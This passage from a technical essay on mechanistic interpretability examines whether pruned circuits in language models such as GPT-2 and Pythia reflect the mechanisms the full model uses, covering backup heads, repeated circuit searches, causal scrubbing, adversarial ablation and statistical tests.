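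A circuit that kept only the contribution $b$ at its original strength would give the right pronoun a probability of 58%. Reaching the target loss would require a probability of about 86%, and so a signal nearly six times as strong. Removing nodes that oppose the signal could amplify it this much, and so could normalisation. Pruning might then turn a minor influence in the full model into the whole explanation, as it does with $h_1$ in the example.

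### How far the criticism reaches

The nonsense task needed three times as many nodes as the real one, which jacob_drori calls somewhat reassuring. The difference matters because a search has far more large circuits to choose from than small ones. Among 10,000 nodes, there are about $10^{33}$ possible circuits with ten nodes and $10^{88}$ with thirty. Finding a good ten-node circuit is much better evidence that the model was already organised for the task than finding a good thirty-node circuit.

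This suggests using nonsense tasks as a baseline. If 30 nodes are enough for a task that the model never learned, a 30-node circuit for a real task of similar difficulty is weak evidence, however good its score. The comparison has to use the same model, target loss and pruning settings, because all of these affect circuit size. The replication set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to averages, so its figure of 30 can't serve as a baseline for their circuits.

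jacob_drori attributes the problem to the pruning algorithm, not to sparse training. A weight-sparse model could have simple mechanisms that this algorithm fails to find. But the main evidence that these models are simpler is that the same algorithm produces smaller circuits from them. jacob_drori therefore proposes developing a better measure of faithfulness, changing the algorithm to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

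Such a measure is hard to find. The replication tried removing each node from the full model, ranking the nodes by how much the loss rose, and counting how many of the top 20 or so appeared in the circuit. All the circuits examined scored badly. However, many of the missing nodes were active on most tokens without any recognisable pattern. They may only keep the later layers' inputs within their normal range, in which case leaving them out of an explanation would be a less serious fault.

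The necessity check that Gao and colleagues ran on their circuits can't rule out that pruning found a route the full model does not use, because the unit $h_1$ also passes it. Their bracket-counting circuit has better support because it correctly predicted mistakes that the unpruned model makes.

A reader of the replication who had seen similar results with another method gave a general explanation. In a large enough network, a search can choose which nodes to remove so that the effects of removing them cancel out and produce almost any target output. As a remedy, the reader proposed keeping the circuit fixed and using a second, adversarial optimisation to choose which of the other nodes to ablate, so as to raise the loss as much as possible.

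In the three-unit network, $h_1$ alone fails this test, because the output is zero if the opponent removes $h_0$ and leaves $h_2$. Keeping only $h_0$ fails too, because removing $h_1$ and leaving $h_2$ gives $-2x$. The smallest circuit that always gives the right sign is $h_0$ and $h_1$ together. If we require the output to stay exactly $x$, we have to keep all three units. The test therefore rules out misleading circuits, but the circuits that pass are larger and include units whose effects cancel in normal use.

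Methods that don't search for the lowest loss may be less exposed to the problem. jacob_drori expected this of attribution graphs, which trace the influence of one feature on another, but hadn't tested it. One reason for caution is that the features in these graphs often come from networks called cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) finds, in a toy model whose true mechanism is known, that a transcoder can replace a computation with several successive steps by a sum of one-step computations. The output is the same, but the explanation omits the intermediate steps.

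## Do the removed connections carry information too?

Pruning can remove an edge that the full model relies on. Suppose the right name is "Tom" and each of the two name-copying heads from earlier raises the logit of "Tom" over that of "Anna" by 3. Together they give "Tom" a probability of 99.8% against "Anna". If a search removes one of them, the probability is still 95%. Accuracy stays at 100% and the KL divergence is only 0.04, although the removed edge carried the same name as the kept one and added just as much to its logit.

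The logit difference does fall, from 6 to 3, so a study that reported it would show that something is missing. But if the two copies meet at a neuron that responds equally to one copy and to two, no score, including the logit difference, could detect the removal of either copy.

### Copies and backups

Both heads in this example are always active, whereas GPT-2's backup heads take over only after an ablation. "The Hydra Effect" (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) names this compensation after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

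A backup head can distort the measurement of a main head's contribution. Suppose the main head adds 4 to the logit difference and the backup adds 0.5. When we ablate the main head, the backup's contribution rises to 3.5. The total falls from 4.5 to 3.5, so the main head seems to contribute 1 instead of 4. A search that only has to preserve accuracy could keep either head. If it keeps only the backup, it removes the edge that carried nearly all of the signal in the intact model.

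We can't correct for this with a fixed factor. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and found that the compensation is usually incomplete and varies widely between prompts. Some of the compensation comes from rescaling in the final normalisation rather than from a backup component.

In a very small network, we can list all the circuits instead of searching for one. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks trained on Boolean functions such as "exactly one of the two inputs is true". As Makou and colleagues recount, a single network contained many circuits that made no errors, and many of these circuits had more than one valid interpretation. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. A trained network can therefore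 have many sufficient circuits, but these networks are far simpler than a language model.

### Searching for a second circuit

Chen and colleagues looked for such alternatives in GPT-2 small. They started from DiscoGP, the learned mask described earlier that sets removed edges to zero, and added a penalty for reusing the edges of earlier circuits. They call the method Overlap-Aware Sheaf Repulsion. If $l_e$ is the trainable number that controls edge $e$, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is close to 1 when the mask tends to keep the edge, the search minimises

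$$L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \frac{\lambda_s}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\sigma(l_e) + \frac{\lambda_o}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges and $R$ is the set of edges in the earlier circuit. The fidelity term rewards good performance on the task. The completeness term rewards circuits whose complement, the edges outside the circuit, performs badly. Every edge that the mask keeps adds a penalty of $\lambda_s/|E|$, and an edge from the earlier circuit adds a further $\lambda_o/|E|$. The second search can still reuse an old edge, but only if the edge improves fidelity or completeness enough to outweigh the larger penalty.

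On indirect object identification, the method found two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. Each chooses the right name every time when all other edges are set to zero. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges in their union, or 4.1%. On eight other tasks, including grammatical agreement and completing the documentation of a Python function, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, with accuracies between 91% and 100%.

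A and B share 96 edges, about twice as many as we would expect by chance, although Chen and colleagues write that the overlap is close to the chance level. Two random sets of these sizes would share $1158 \times 1289 / 32491 \approx 46$ edges, with a standard deviation of between 6 and 7. The overlap is therefore very unlikely to be accidental, particularly since the search penalized each shared edge.

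The penalty also accounts for much of the difference between the circuits. Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times with the penalty and 20 times without it. The table compares A and B with the first two circuits from each series:

| Pair of circuits | Edges in each | Shared edges | Share of the union | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1,158 and 1,289 | 96 | 4.1% | 46 |
| First two runs with the penalty | 918 and 949 | 213 | 12.9% | 27 |
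| First two runs without the penalty | 897 and 971 | 292 | 18.5% | 27 |

Chen and colleagues warn that an overlap of around 20% could give an "illusion of algorithmic consistency", because few researchers would run the search often enough to see how much the circuits vary. Over the 20 runs with the penalty, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 of them appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits have almost no structure in common.

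But 20 random sets of this size would share no edges, and their union would contain about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many. So the search repeatedly finds the same part of the network. Circuits A and B also use mostly the same nodes. Each contains around 70% of GPT-2's nodes, and of the nodes that appear in at least one circuit, 64% appear in both, compared with about 54% for random sets of nodes. The circuits differ much more in how their nodes are connected.

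### Does the second circuit work inside the full model?

Chen and colleagues distinguish their result from backup behaviour. They argue that the circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation", so the model has several mechanisms for the task at once. But they tested A and B each with all other edges set to zero, which is far from normal operation.

A better test is to delete each circuit from the full model and run what remains. Deleting A leaves 31,333 edges, including 1,193 of B's 1,289, since the two circuits share only 96. The remaining model chooses the right name only 46.2% of the time, slightly less often than guessing would, although we might expect it to keep working if B were an independent second route. Deleting B instead gives 45.8%.

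At least three explanations are possible. First, B may work only when the rest of the network is inactive. The other 30,140 edges in A's complement are still active, and many now carry signals that the loss of A has distorted. These signals may overwhelm what B's edges contribute.

Second, B may depend on the 96 shared edges, which disappear when we delete A. To distinguish this from the first explanation, we could delete only the 1,062 edges that A doesn't share with B. This would leave B complete, so if the model still failed, the loss of shared edges couldn't be the cause.

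Third, the completeness term gives a better score to circuits whose removal ruins performance on the task. Among the many sets of edges that can perform the task, the search therefore tends to select those that include edges the rest of the model also depends on. The complement then performs poorly partly because of the objective, so its poor performance is weaker evidence about how many routes the model has.

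### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues' other experiments make the second explanation more plausible. The 11 edges shared by all 20 circuits for indirect object identification scored over 90% by themselves. An exhaustive search among these 11 found three that together scored 86.7%: one from the input to the first MLP, one from this MLP to the value input of a late attention head (layer 10, head 7), and one from that head to the output.

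Removing these three edges from the circuits found with the overlap penalty reduced average accuracy to 52.3%. Without them, the remaining edges of each circuit, about 900 on average, were nearly useless. When the search wasn't allowed to use any of the three, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. This suggests that the circuits aren't separate routes but may share a small core, with different supporting edges in each.

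Chen and colleagues reject this interpretation because, after splitting the task in two, they found sparse circuits for each half that performed well without any of the three edges. In one half, the right answer is always the first name mentioned, as in "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to". In the other half, it is always the second name.

But splitting the task makes it easier. A circuit for the first half can always choose the first name without checking which name appears twice. That rule would fail on half of the mixed prompts. So the result shows that the two simpler tasks can be done without the core, but not that the original task can.

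Removing any one of these three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. The edges form a chain, and removing one already breaks it, so it is hard to see why removing a second should do so much more damage. If the model had merely lost the information, it would be guessing and would score about 50%. At 31%, it picks the wrong name more often than the right one.

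We can infer from the three edges how the small circuit probably works. Nothing reaches the head's query or key, so the head must attend equally to all the tokens so far, and it can distinguish the names by little except how often they appear. In "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Anna gave the bill to", the wrong name, "Anna", appears twice and the right one, "Tom", appears once. If the head lowers a name's score by 1 for each appearance, "Anna" loses 2 and "Tom" loses 1, so the circuit chooses "Tom".

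This fits earlier findings about the head. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the task, identified the head as one of the "negative" heads, which lower the score of the right name in the intact model. If this account is correct, the same head that lowers the right name's score in the full model produces that name in the three-edge circuit. The common core would then be another route created by the mask, and finding it repeatedly wouldn't show that the model uses it.

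### The argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits for the same task. They assume that each edge $e$ makes a fixed contribution $J_e(x)$ to the logits on prompt $x$, and that the contributions of the kept edges simply add up. With this assumption, two circuits behave alike if their sums are nearly equal. The proof has four steps:

1. List each circuit's effect on every logit that matters, for every prompt in the test set. With $N$ prompts and $m$ logits, this gives $D = Nm$ numbers per circuit.
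2. Round each number to a multiple of $\delta$. If there are more circuits than possible lists of rounded numbers, at least two circuits must have the same list, so their effects differ by at most $\delta$ on every logit.
3. If there are enough circuits for each list, at least one list must belong to two circuits that have few edges in common.
4. If the full model's leading answer is ahead by at least $\gamma$ on every prompt, changing each logit by less than $\gamma/2$ can't alter any answer. Circuits that stay this close to the full model therefore have the same accuracy.

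The first three steps show only that two different circuits can agree with each other, possibly on the wrong answers. To conclude that both match the full model, the proof assumes that the logits of *any* pruned version stay within $\delta$ of the full model's. This is close to assuming the conclusion, since it means that pruning never does much harm.

There may also be too few circuits for the argument to work. In the proof's simplified graph, GPT-2 small has 156 edges, and there are about $6 \times 10^{45}$ ways to keep half of them. If we look only at the logits of the two names, and rounding leaves 100 possible values for each, there are 10,000 combinations per prompt and $10^{44}$ for 11 prompts. With 12 prompts there are $10^{48}$, more than the number of circuits, so the argument no longer guarantees that at least two circuits agree. The finer graph with 32,491 edges has far more circuits,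 but requiring agreement on all of GPT-2's 50,257 logits would increase the number of combinations by much more.

The assumption that contributions add up is also doubtful here, because it is an approximation for small changes to the full model, and circuits A and B each leave out about 96% of the edges. The proof makes it plausible that different circuits can match on a small test, but the experiments are better evidence about GPT-2.

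### Agreement between repeated searches

If several sets of edges can perform the task, we might expect repeated searches to find different ones. Bhaskar and colleagues report that Edge Pruning is "remarkably consistent" across random starting points, but they mean the sparsity and faithfulness of its circuits, which can match even when the edges differ.

Chen and colleagues checked the edges themselves, using two different objectives on indirect object identification:

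| Objective for Edge Pruning | Average number of edges | Edges in every circuit | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the full model | 499 | 226 | 34.0% | 96.95% |
| Loss on the correct answer | 320 | 35 | 6.4% | 98.65% |

When the search used the loss on the correct answer, the circuits differed greatly even without a penalty on overlap. They were considerably more alike when the search used the KL objective, which matches the full model's probabilities, probably because fewer sets of edges can reproduce a whole distribution than can choose between two names. Chen and colleagues think the KL objective makes the search keep edges that have little to do with the task. But if the aim is to explain the full model, a circuit should also reproduce its probabilities, so circuits found with the other objective agree less partly because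 that objective is easier to meet.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that there is a single mechanism either. Suppose one of two copying heads raises the logit difference by 3.1 and the other by 2.9. A search that can keep only one will choose the stronger head every time, even though the head it removes copies the same name and provides nearly half of the signal in the intact model. Consistent results may therefore show which edges the optimiser selects, but not whether other edges perform the same function.

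The circuits ACDC finds also overlap only partly. Chen and colleagues changed just the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer. When removed edges carried corrupted values, the circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 of these appeared in every circuit. So about half of a typical circuit didn't depend on the order.

### Different circuits, same computation

Makou and colleagues studied this variation more closely and reached a different conclusion from Chen and colleagues. They used ACDC to find circuits for token copying in five Pythia models, a family of language models with public training data. Each prompt contains a sequence of random words, some other words, and then the start of the first sequence again, and the model has to supply the next word. Makou and colleagues grouped the words into four bands by how common they are in the training data and added a fifth condition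 that mixed the bands. They used three sets of prompts for each condition and model, which gave them 75 circuits.

Most of the variation between the models' circuits was unrelated to how common the words were. The overlap between circuits from different frequency bands ranged from 37% in the largest model to 76% in the smallest. Circuits from different sets of prompts in the same band overlapped only slightly more, by 39% to 80%.

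To see what the differing edges do, Makou and colleagues first kept only the edges that appeared in all five conditions. This core recovered 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest share in the largest model. They then added the edges that appeared in only one condition. Those edges should help mainly with rare words if they perform a computation specific to rare words.

The added edges helped almost equally with all the words. The average improvement on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as on the condition the edges came from. Added to the core, these edges raised accuracy by about 12 points in the smallest model and 76 points in the largest, but they achieved nothing without it. Adding the same number of random edges to the core helped very little.

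This is strong evidence that removed connections can carry useful information. ACDC had removed these edges from the circuits for the other four conditions, yet they can greatly improve performance on those conditions. The complete circuits can do without them only because other edges serve a similar function. In the four larger models, keeping the edges found in most of the five conditions restored at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

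Makou and colleagues therefore regard the circuits as different samples from a set of interchangeable subgraphs that perform the same computation. The usual parts of the copying mechanism, heads that attend to the previous token and heads that find the earlier sequence, are connected mostly by edges shared across all five conditions. Many of the edges found in only one condition come from heads that attend to the first token or spread their attention widely. These edges help the circuit work but don't appear to form a second copying mechanism.

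To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt after one cue, and to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer after another. In six trained models where ablation had already shown that the two rules relied on different components, the tests found differences in both the structure and the behaviour of the circuits. This makes it less likely that the original tests missed a difference between rare and common words.

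Their result is compatible with that of Chen and colleagues if we distinguish a circuit's edges from its mechanism. Two circuits with few edges in common may still move the same information through the same main steps, with different edges supporting those steps. Chen and colleagues show that the edges can differ greatly, but not that A and B compute the answer in different ways. Even so, neither set of edges can be a complete list of the connections that carry useful information.

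### What deleting a circuit rules out

If the full model has a completely separate route for a task, deleting a circuit should leave the task intact. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, deleting the circuit reduced copying accuracy to 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to at most 0.44% for the other six. Circuits in the largest model had about 3% of its edges, so the model failed even though about 97% remained. Gao and colleagues' deletion test on weight-sparse transformers, mentioned earlier, gave a similar result.

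These results count against a second route that is complete, separate and ready to use. They don't rule out duplicates that share an edge with the circuit. Suppose one edge brings a name to two heads, and either head can copy it to the output. A circuit containing that edge and one of the heads is enough for the task. Deleting this circuit also stops the name from reaching the other head, so the model fails and the test doesn't reveal the duplicate.

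Deletion can also disrupt a route that shares no edges with the circuit. If the deleted edges carry corrupted values, those values may push later parts of the model toward a different name. A second route might still transmit the right name, but too weakly to outweigh the wrong one. So when deletion ruins performance, either every other route shares an edge with the circuit, or the deletion has disrupted the routes that remain.

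Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched directly for backup circuits. They studied how four language models complete phrases such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for an inanimate cause. They scored each model by the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for inanimate things.

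They ranked the edges with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method described earlier, and found circuits that recovered at least 85% of the effect of changing the verb. They deleted each circuit and searched the remaining edges for another. In a separate test, they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked edges before searching again. On their scale, 1 means that a circuit recovers the full effect and 0 means that it recovers none:

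| Model | Best new circuit after deleting the first circuit | Best new circuit after deleting 20 edges | All remaining edges after deleting 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0002 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0001 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.00003 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

Punzo and colleagues found no strong backup circuit in either test. They conclude that the original circuits aren't just one choice among many equivalent ones. They acknowledge, however, that a backup might be spread over many edges or that finding one might require a different method.

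The last column shows that the second search had little chance of succeeding. Deleting just 20 edges removed nearly all of the effect from the whole remaining model. The best new circuits scored almost the same as the whole remaining model, as we would expect if there was nothing better to find. The search therefore adds little to the deletion test.

The choice of edges may explain the failure better than a lack of duplicates does. One of the most important edges, from the input to the first MLP, carries much of the information about the verb into the model. Punzo and colleagues replaced deleted signals with those from the other prompt, so the later layers received information about "flooded" instead of "inspected". Even if ten later heads each carried a copy of the verb's meaning, all ten could have received the wrong verb. Testing for duplicates among these heads would require leaving the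 first edge intact and deleting later ones.

Their other deletions suggest that the effect is spread across more edges further down the ranking. They divided the edges ranked 21 to 200 into groups of 20 and deleted one group at a time. Deleting the most damaging group still left between 58% and 74% of the effect, depending on the model. None of these groups was essential, but some edges outside the top 20 clearly mattered.

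### What a removed edge tells us

If a search removes an edge and the circuit still performs well, the task can be done without that edge under the conditions of the test. With KL divergence, we can also limit how much restoring the edge could help. If the finished circuit has a divergence of 0.05 from the full model, putting the edge back can lower it by at most 0.05, because divergence can't fall below zero. The edge can therefore improve the match only slightly *when the other edges in the circuit are present*.

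This condition makes the claim much weaker than saying that the edge carries no information. Suppose the right answer $Y$ is equally likely to be either of two names, and that the signals $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ each identify it perfectly. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another,

$$I(Z_B; Y) = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad I(Z_B; Y \mid Z_A) = 0.$$

$Z_B$ contains all the information about the answer, but adds none once $Z_A$ is known. Pruning can remove $Z_B$ because it is redundant given $Z_A$, so its removal doesn't show that $Z_B$ contains little information about the answer on its own, or that the intact model doesn't use it.

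Repeated searches can strengthen the evidence that an edge is unimportant. In Chen and colleagues' 20 runs with the overlap penalty, 25,109 of GPT-2's 32,491 edges never appeared in a circuit. Many of these edges may do little for indirect object identification. But the search also penalizes every edge it keeps, which puts edges with weak effects at a disadvantage. If one edge raises the logit difference by 5 and a thousand others raise it by 0.01 each, every search will keep the strong edge and drop the thousand weak ones, even though together they contribute twice as much in the intact model.

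## Which further tests show that a surviving connection is one the model uses?

A pruned circuit can perform a task by a route that the full model hardly uses, so researchers have looked for evidence beyond the pruning score. They test their methods on models whose mechanism they already know, replace the removed parts with harsher substitutes, compare circuits with random ones, and measure what passes along the edges of the intact model.

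### Models with a known mechanism

Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two transformers built with Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights. One runs the "x"-counting program described earlier, and the other reverses a list. Because the program fixes every step of the computation, researchers know exactly which edges each model uses. With removed edges set to zero, Edge Pruning found exactly those edges in both models.

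This shows that the method can find a mechanism when there is only one to find. Passing this test is weak evidence that a method will perform well on a trained language model, because ACDC also recovers compiled circuits perfectly when it replaces removed activations with zeros, yet it did much worse than Edge Pruning on the indirect-object task in GPT-2. A compiled model contains little beyond what its program needs, so it has none of the duplicates, backup heads and opposing signals that mislead a search in GPT-2.

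*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests whether the better of two circuits of equal size gets the higher faithfulness score. It uses ten tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small, semi-synthetic transformers that each come with a specified circuit, and four tasks in ordinary pretrained models for which earlier researchers had published circuits.

The team scored every circuit in two ways. Its faithfulness $F$ was the negative KL divergence from the intact model on 100 prompts. Its behaviour $Q$ was the share of answers on 100 new prompts that matched the intact model's, mistakes included. (On the task of choosing a later end year, any later year counted.) The score misranks a better circuit $B$ and a worse circuit $W$ if

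$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B).$$

The first experiment used known or published circuits instead of searching for new ones. The team replaced between one edge and 75% of each circuit's edges with random edges from outside it, then compared the results. When removed edges carried values from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs in the pretrained models and 0.7% to 16.3% in the InterpBench models. When removed edges carried zeros, the rate on the later-year task rose to 53.4%, which is worse than chance, and the circuit with the higher score gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the other.

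The team then ran four search methods with 30 random seeds per task and 100 search prompts per seed. This gave 1,680 circuits, each the same size as the known circuit for its task. The table shows how often the worse of two circuits found by the same method had higher faithfulness. The average loss in $Q$, in percentage points, is in brackets. Edge-SP is a learned mask over edges.

| Search method | Pretrained models, other prompts' values | Pretrained models, zeros | InterpBench, other prompts' values | InterpBench, zeros |
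|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 44.1% (4.1) | 7.2% (0.3) | 29.5% (6.0) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 37.6% (1.4) | 2.5% (0.1) | 5.7% (0.3) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 39.9% (1.4) | 8.4% (0.3) | 51.9% (1.5) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 42.9% (11.8) | 16.2% (0.1) | 38.9% (0.3) |

Most of the reversals with other prompts' values are small. In the pretrained models, the average loss is one or two points, which is only one or two of the 100 test prompts, so a new set of prompts might reverse many of these comparisons. Some losses were larger in the experiment with exchanged edges, where 333 of the 2,879 reversals in pretrained models involved a loss of at least five points.

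The high rates for zeros have a different weakness. The team scored these circuits using zeros as replacements, but always measured $Q$ using values from other prompts. Miller and colleagues found in their tiny transformer that the two kinds of ablation can require different edges. The high rates are good evidence that a score obtained with one kind of replacement doesn't carry over to another, but we can't tell from them which of the two circuits is closer to the model's mechanism.

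The team's explanation is "context distortion", in which the kept parts receive altered inputs and some circuits happen to be less affected by this than others. To test it, they chose 100 misranked pairs and restored the normal signals on some of the removed edges. In 96 pairs, they found a set of edges whose restoration corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the receiving nodes was enough. But they could try up to 50 random sets per pair, and some sets restored 80% of the nodes, which brings any circuit close to the intact model. Applying the same restorations to correctly ranked pairs and counting how many became misranked would show how easily a ranking flips in either direction.

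Even $Q$ doesn't identify the mechanism. On all ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits EAP-IG found matched the model's answers, on average, at least as often as the known circuit did. On one task, they scored 100% and the known circuit scored 97.8%. The team acknowledges this limit.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit may contain the right edge while the researcher is wrong about what the edge carries. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues described in 2022, tests both the choice of edges and the claims about what they carry. The researcher first states what each node's output depends on, then replaces that output with its value on another prompt that should be equivalent under this hypothesis. If a node is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the replacement can come from any prompt. The researcher makes these replacements throughout the network and compares the resulting performance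 with the unmodified model's.

Suppose we think that, on the prompt "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Anna gave the bill to", a certain head carries the right name and nothing else of importance. We can test this by replacing the head's output with its output on "When Tom and Maria left the office, Maria handed the keys to", where the right name is also "Tom". If the hypothesis is correct, the model should still answer "Tom". But if the head instead signals whether the right name came first or second, the replacement changes "second" to "first", the model answers "Anna", and the hypothesis fails. Ordinary pruning would keep the head in either case, so we couldn't use it to tell which explanation is right.

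If a hypothesis passes, the distinctions it omits make little difference to performance on these prompts. A pass is more informative when the hypothesis omits more distinctions. If we claimed that every node depends on the exact wording of the whole prompt, the procedure could only replace each value with itself, so the hypothesis would pass perfectly without explaining anything.

The result can also depend on how the experimenter draws the replacements. In the network $y = h_0 + 3h_1 - 3h_2$ discussed earlier, $h_1$ alone is a misleading circuit because $h_2$ always cancels it. If we take the values of $h_0$ and $h_2$ from the same other input $x'$, the output is $3x - 2x'$, which always has the right sign, so the misleading circuit passes the test. If we take them from two separate inputs, the sign is wrong a quarter of the time. The circuit passes with a shared input because the values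 of $h_0$ and $h_2$ still match, and separate draws break that relation.

### Switching on some of the discarded parts

Removing only some of the discarded parts exposes cancellation more systematically. Suppose a circuit leaves out 1,000 nodes, of which 500 each add 0.1 to the logit difference and 500 each subtract 0.1. Removing all 1,000 doesn't change the logit difference, so the circuit passes the usual test. Removing a random half typically shifts it by about 1.6. An adversarial algorithm, which picks the most harmful subset, would remove only the 500 nodes that increase the logit difference and lower it by 50.

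Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build this requirement into a method for taking a whole model apart, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Its parts are smaller than heads or MLPs. The method writes every weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top,$$

each of which reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. A separate network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each piece at each position in the text, from 0 for a piece that we can remove to 1 for one that has to stay. If $W(m)$ stands for the weights with each piece multiplied by a mask value $m_c$, training pushes the model towards

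$$\text{KL}\big(f(x; W)\,\|\,f(x; W(m))\big) \approx 0 \quad\text{for every } m \text{ with } g_c \le m_c \le 1.$$

Ordinary pruning tests whether the circuit works by itself. A stricter test requires every set of parts that includes the circuit to work. If two parts cancel each other out, removing both preserves the model's behavior but removing only one changes it, so this test counts both as important.

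Testing every mask is impossible, so the training uses some random masks and finds others by gradient ascent, changing the mask step by step to do as much damage as possible. The group's earlier paper, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), used only random masks. Random masks expose cancellation but are otherwise fairly lenient, because on average they leave half of each unimportant piece in place. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Keeping only the pieces with some importance raised its cross-entropy from 2.71 to 2.94, while random masks raised it only to 2.84.

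An adversary that can choose a different set of nodes to remove for each prompt would also reject good circuits. Suppose the 1,000 discarded nodes really are irrelevant, and each randomly adds 0.1 to the logit difference or subtracts 0.1 from it on every prompt. On any single prompt, about 500 of them raise the difference, and the adversary can lower it by about 50 by removing those. If it must choose one set for 100 prompts, the random effects largely average out, and it can lower the difference by only about 4 on average. When nodes really cancel each other, each one pushes in the same direction on every prompt, so the adversary can still lower the difference by about 50. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary in their evaluation choose one setting per piece for a whole batch of 128 texts.

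Even with this restriction, their decomposition withstands only a weak attack. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. They describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and clearly not robust to 160. They also argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, so it is unclear how many steps a faithful explanation should survive. One could calibrate the attack by running it against random sets of pieces of the same size.

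A pruned circuit that withstands such an adversary doesn't depend on all the discarded edges being off together. But the test can't detect duplicates. If the circuit contains one of two name-copying heads, the answer stays correct whether the other head is on or off.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pieces VPD produces in attention layers typically span several heads, so an edge between two heads may carry parts of several different computations. Even a correct map of such edges could then be hard to interpret.

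### Statistical tests and random circuits

Whether a circuit is better than chance is a statistical question, and Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed five tests for it. They applied them to six circuits. Two were the Tracr programs on which Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning. Researchers had found the others by hand: those for indirect objects and later end years in GPT-2 small, and those for continuing a repeated sequence and completing Python documentation in smaller transformers. Three of the tests are strict:

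- **Equivalence.** The circuit should get a higher task score than the full model on about half the prompts (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence.** After the experimenter deletes the circuit, the scores of the remaining model should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge from the circuit should change the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those. Each real edge has to matter more than 90% of the added ones.

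| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated sequences | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later end year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit's logit difference is higher than the full model's, but doesn't measure by how much. A circuit whose logit difference is always 0.01 below the full model's would fail, while one that is randomly 5 above or 5 below it would pass. Failing the test is therefore not a serious objection by itself. The minimality results are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the later-year circuit, and about 20% from the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Passing the minimality test shows that the circuit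 needs each of its edges, but the full model may not need them if it has other routes.

A circuit passes the tests for equivalence and independence unless the prompts provide enough evidence against it, so using fewer prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often a bad circuit would pass because there were too few prompts.

The other two tests compare the circuit with 100 random ones. The circuits for indirect objects and later end years were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Random circuits are a weak baseline even at that size, because they can easily lack edges the task needs. If a task needs 100 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 90%, it keeps all 100 only about once in 38,000 draws. Outperforming such circuits shows that the chosen one contains edges the task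 needs, but not that the extra edges are harmless or that the circuit has the right route.

The last test compares deleting a circuit with deleting equally many random edges from the rest of the model. For all four circuits found by hand, deleting the circuit did more damage. But with counterfactual values, deleting the circuit for indirect objects or later years did more damage than deleting everything. This can happen because replacing every signal with its value on the corrupted prompt gives the model's ordinary output on that prompt, while deleting only the circuit mixes signals from both prompts and may produce an answer that neither prompt would. The effect disappeared when deleted signals were set to zero instead. Shi and colleagues conclude that deletion alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

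### Measuring flow in the intact model

Ablation always changes the network we want to explain. Measuring information flow directly avoids this, but requires a definition of flow that works when several edges carry a message together.

Suppose a node sends a message $M$, which is 0 or 1, to another node. It also draws a random key $K$, sends the key along one edge, and sends the exclusive-or of the two along another. The exclusive-or, written $M \oplus K$, is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1:

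| Message $M$ | First edge: $K$ | Second edge: $M \oplus K$ |
|---|---|---|
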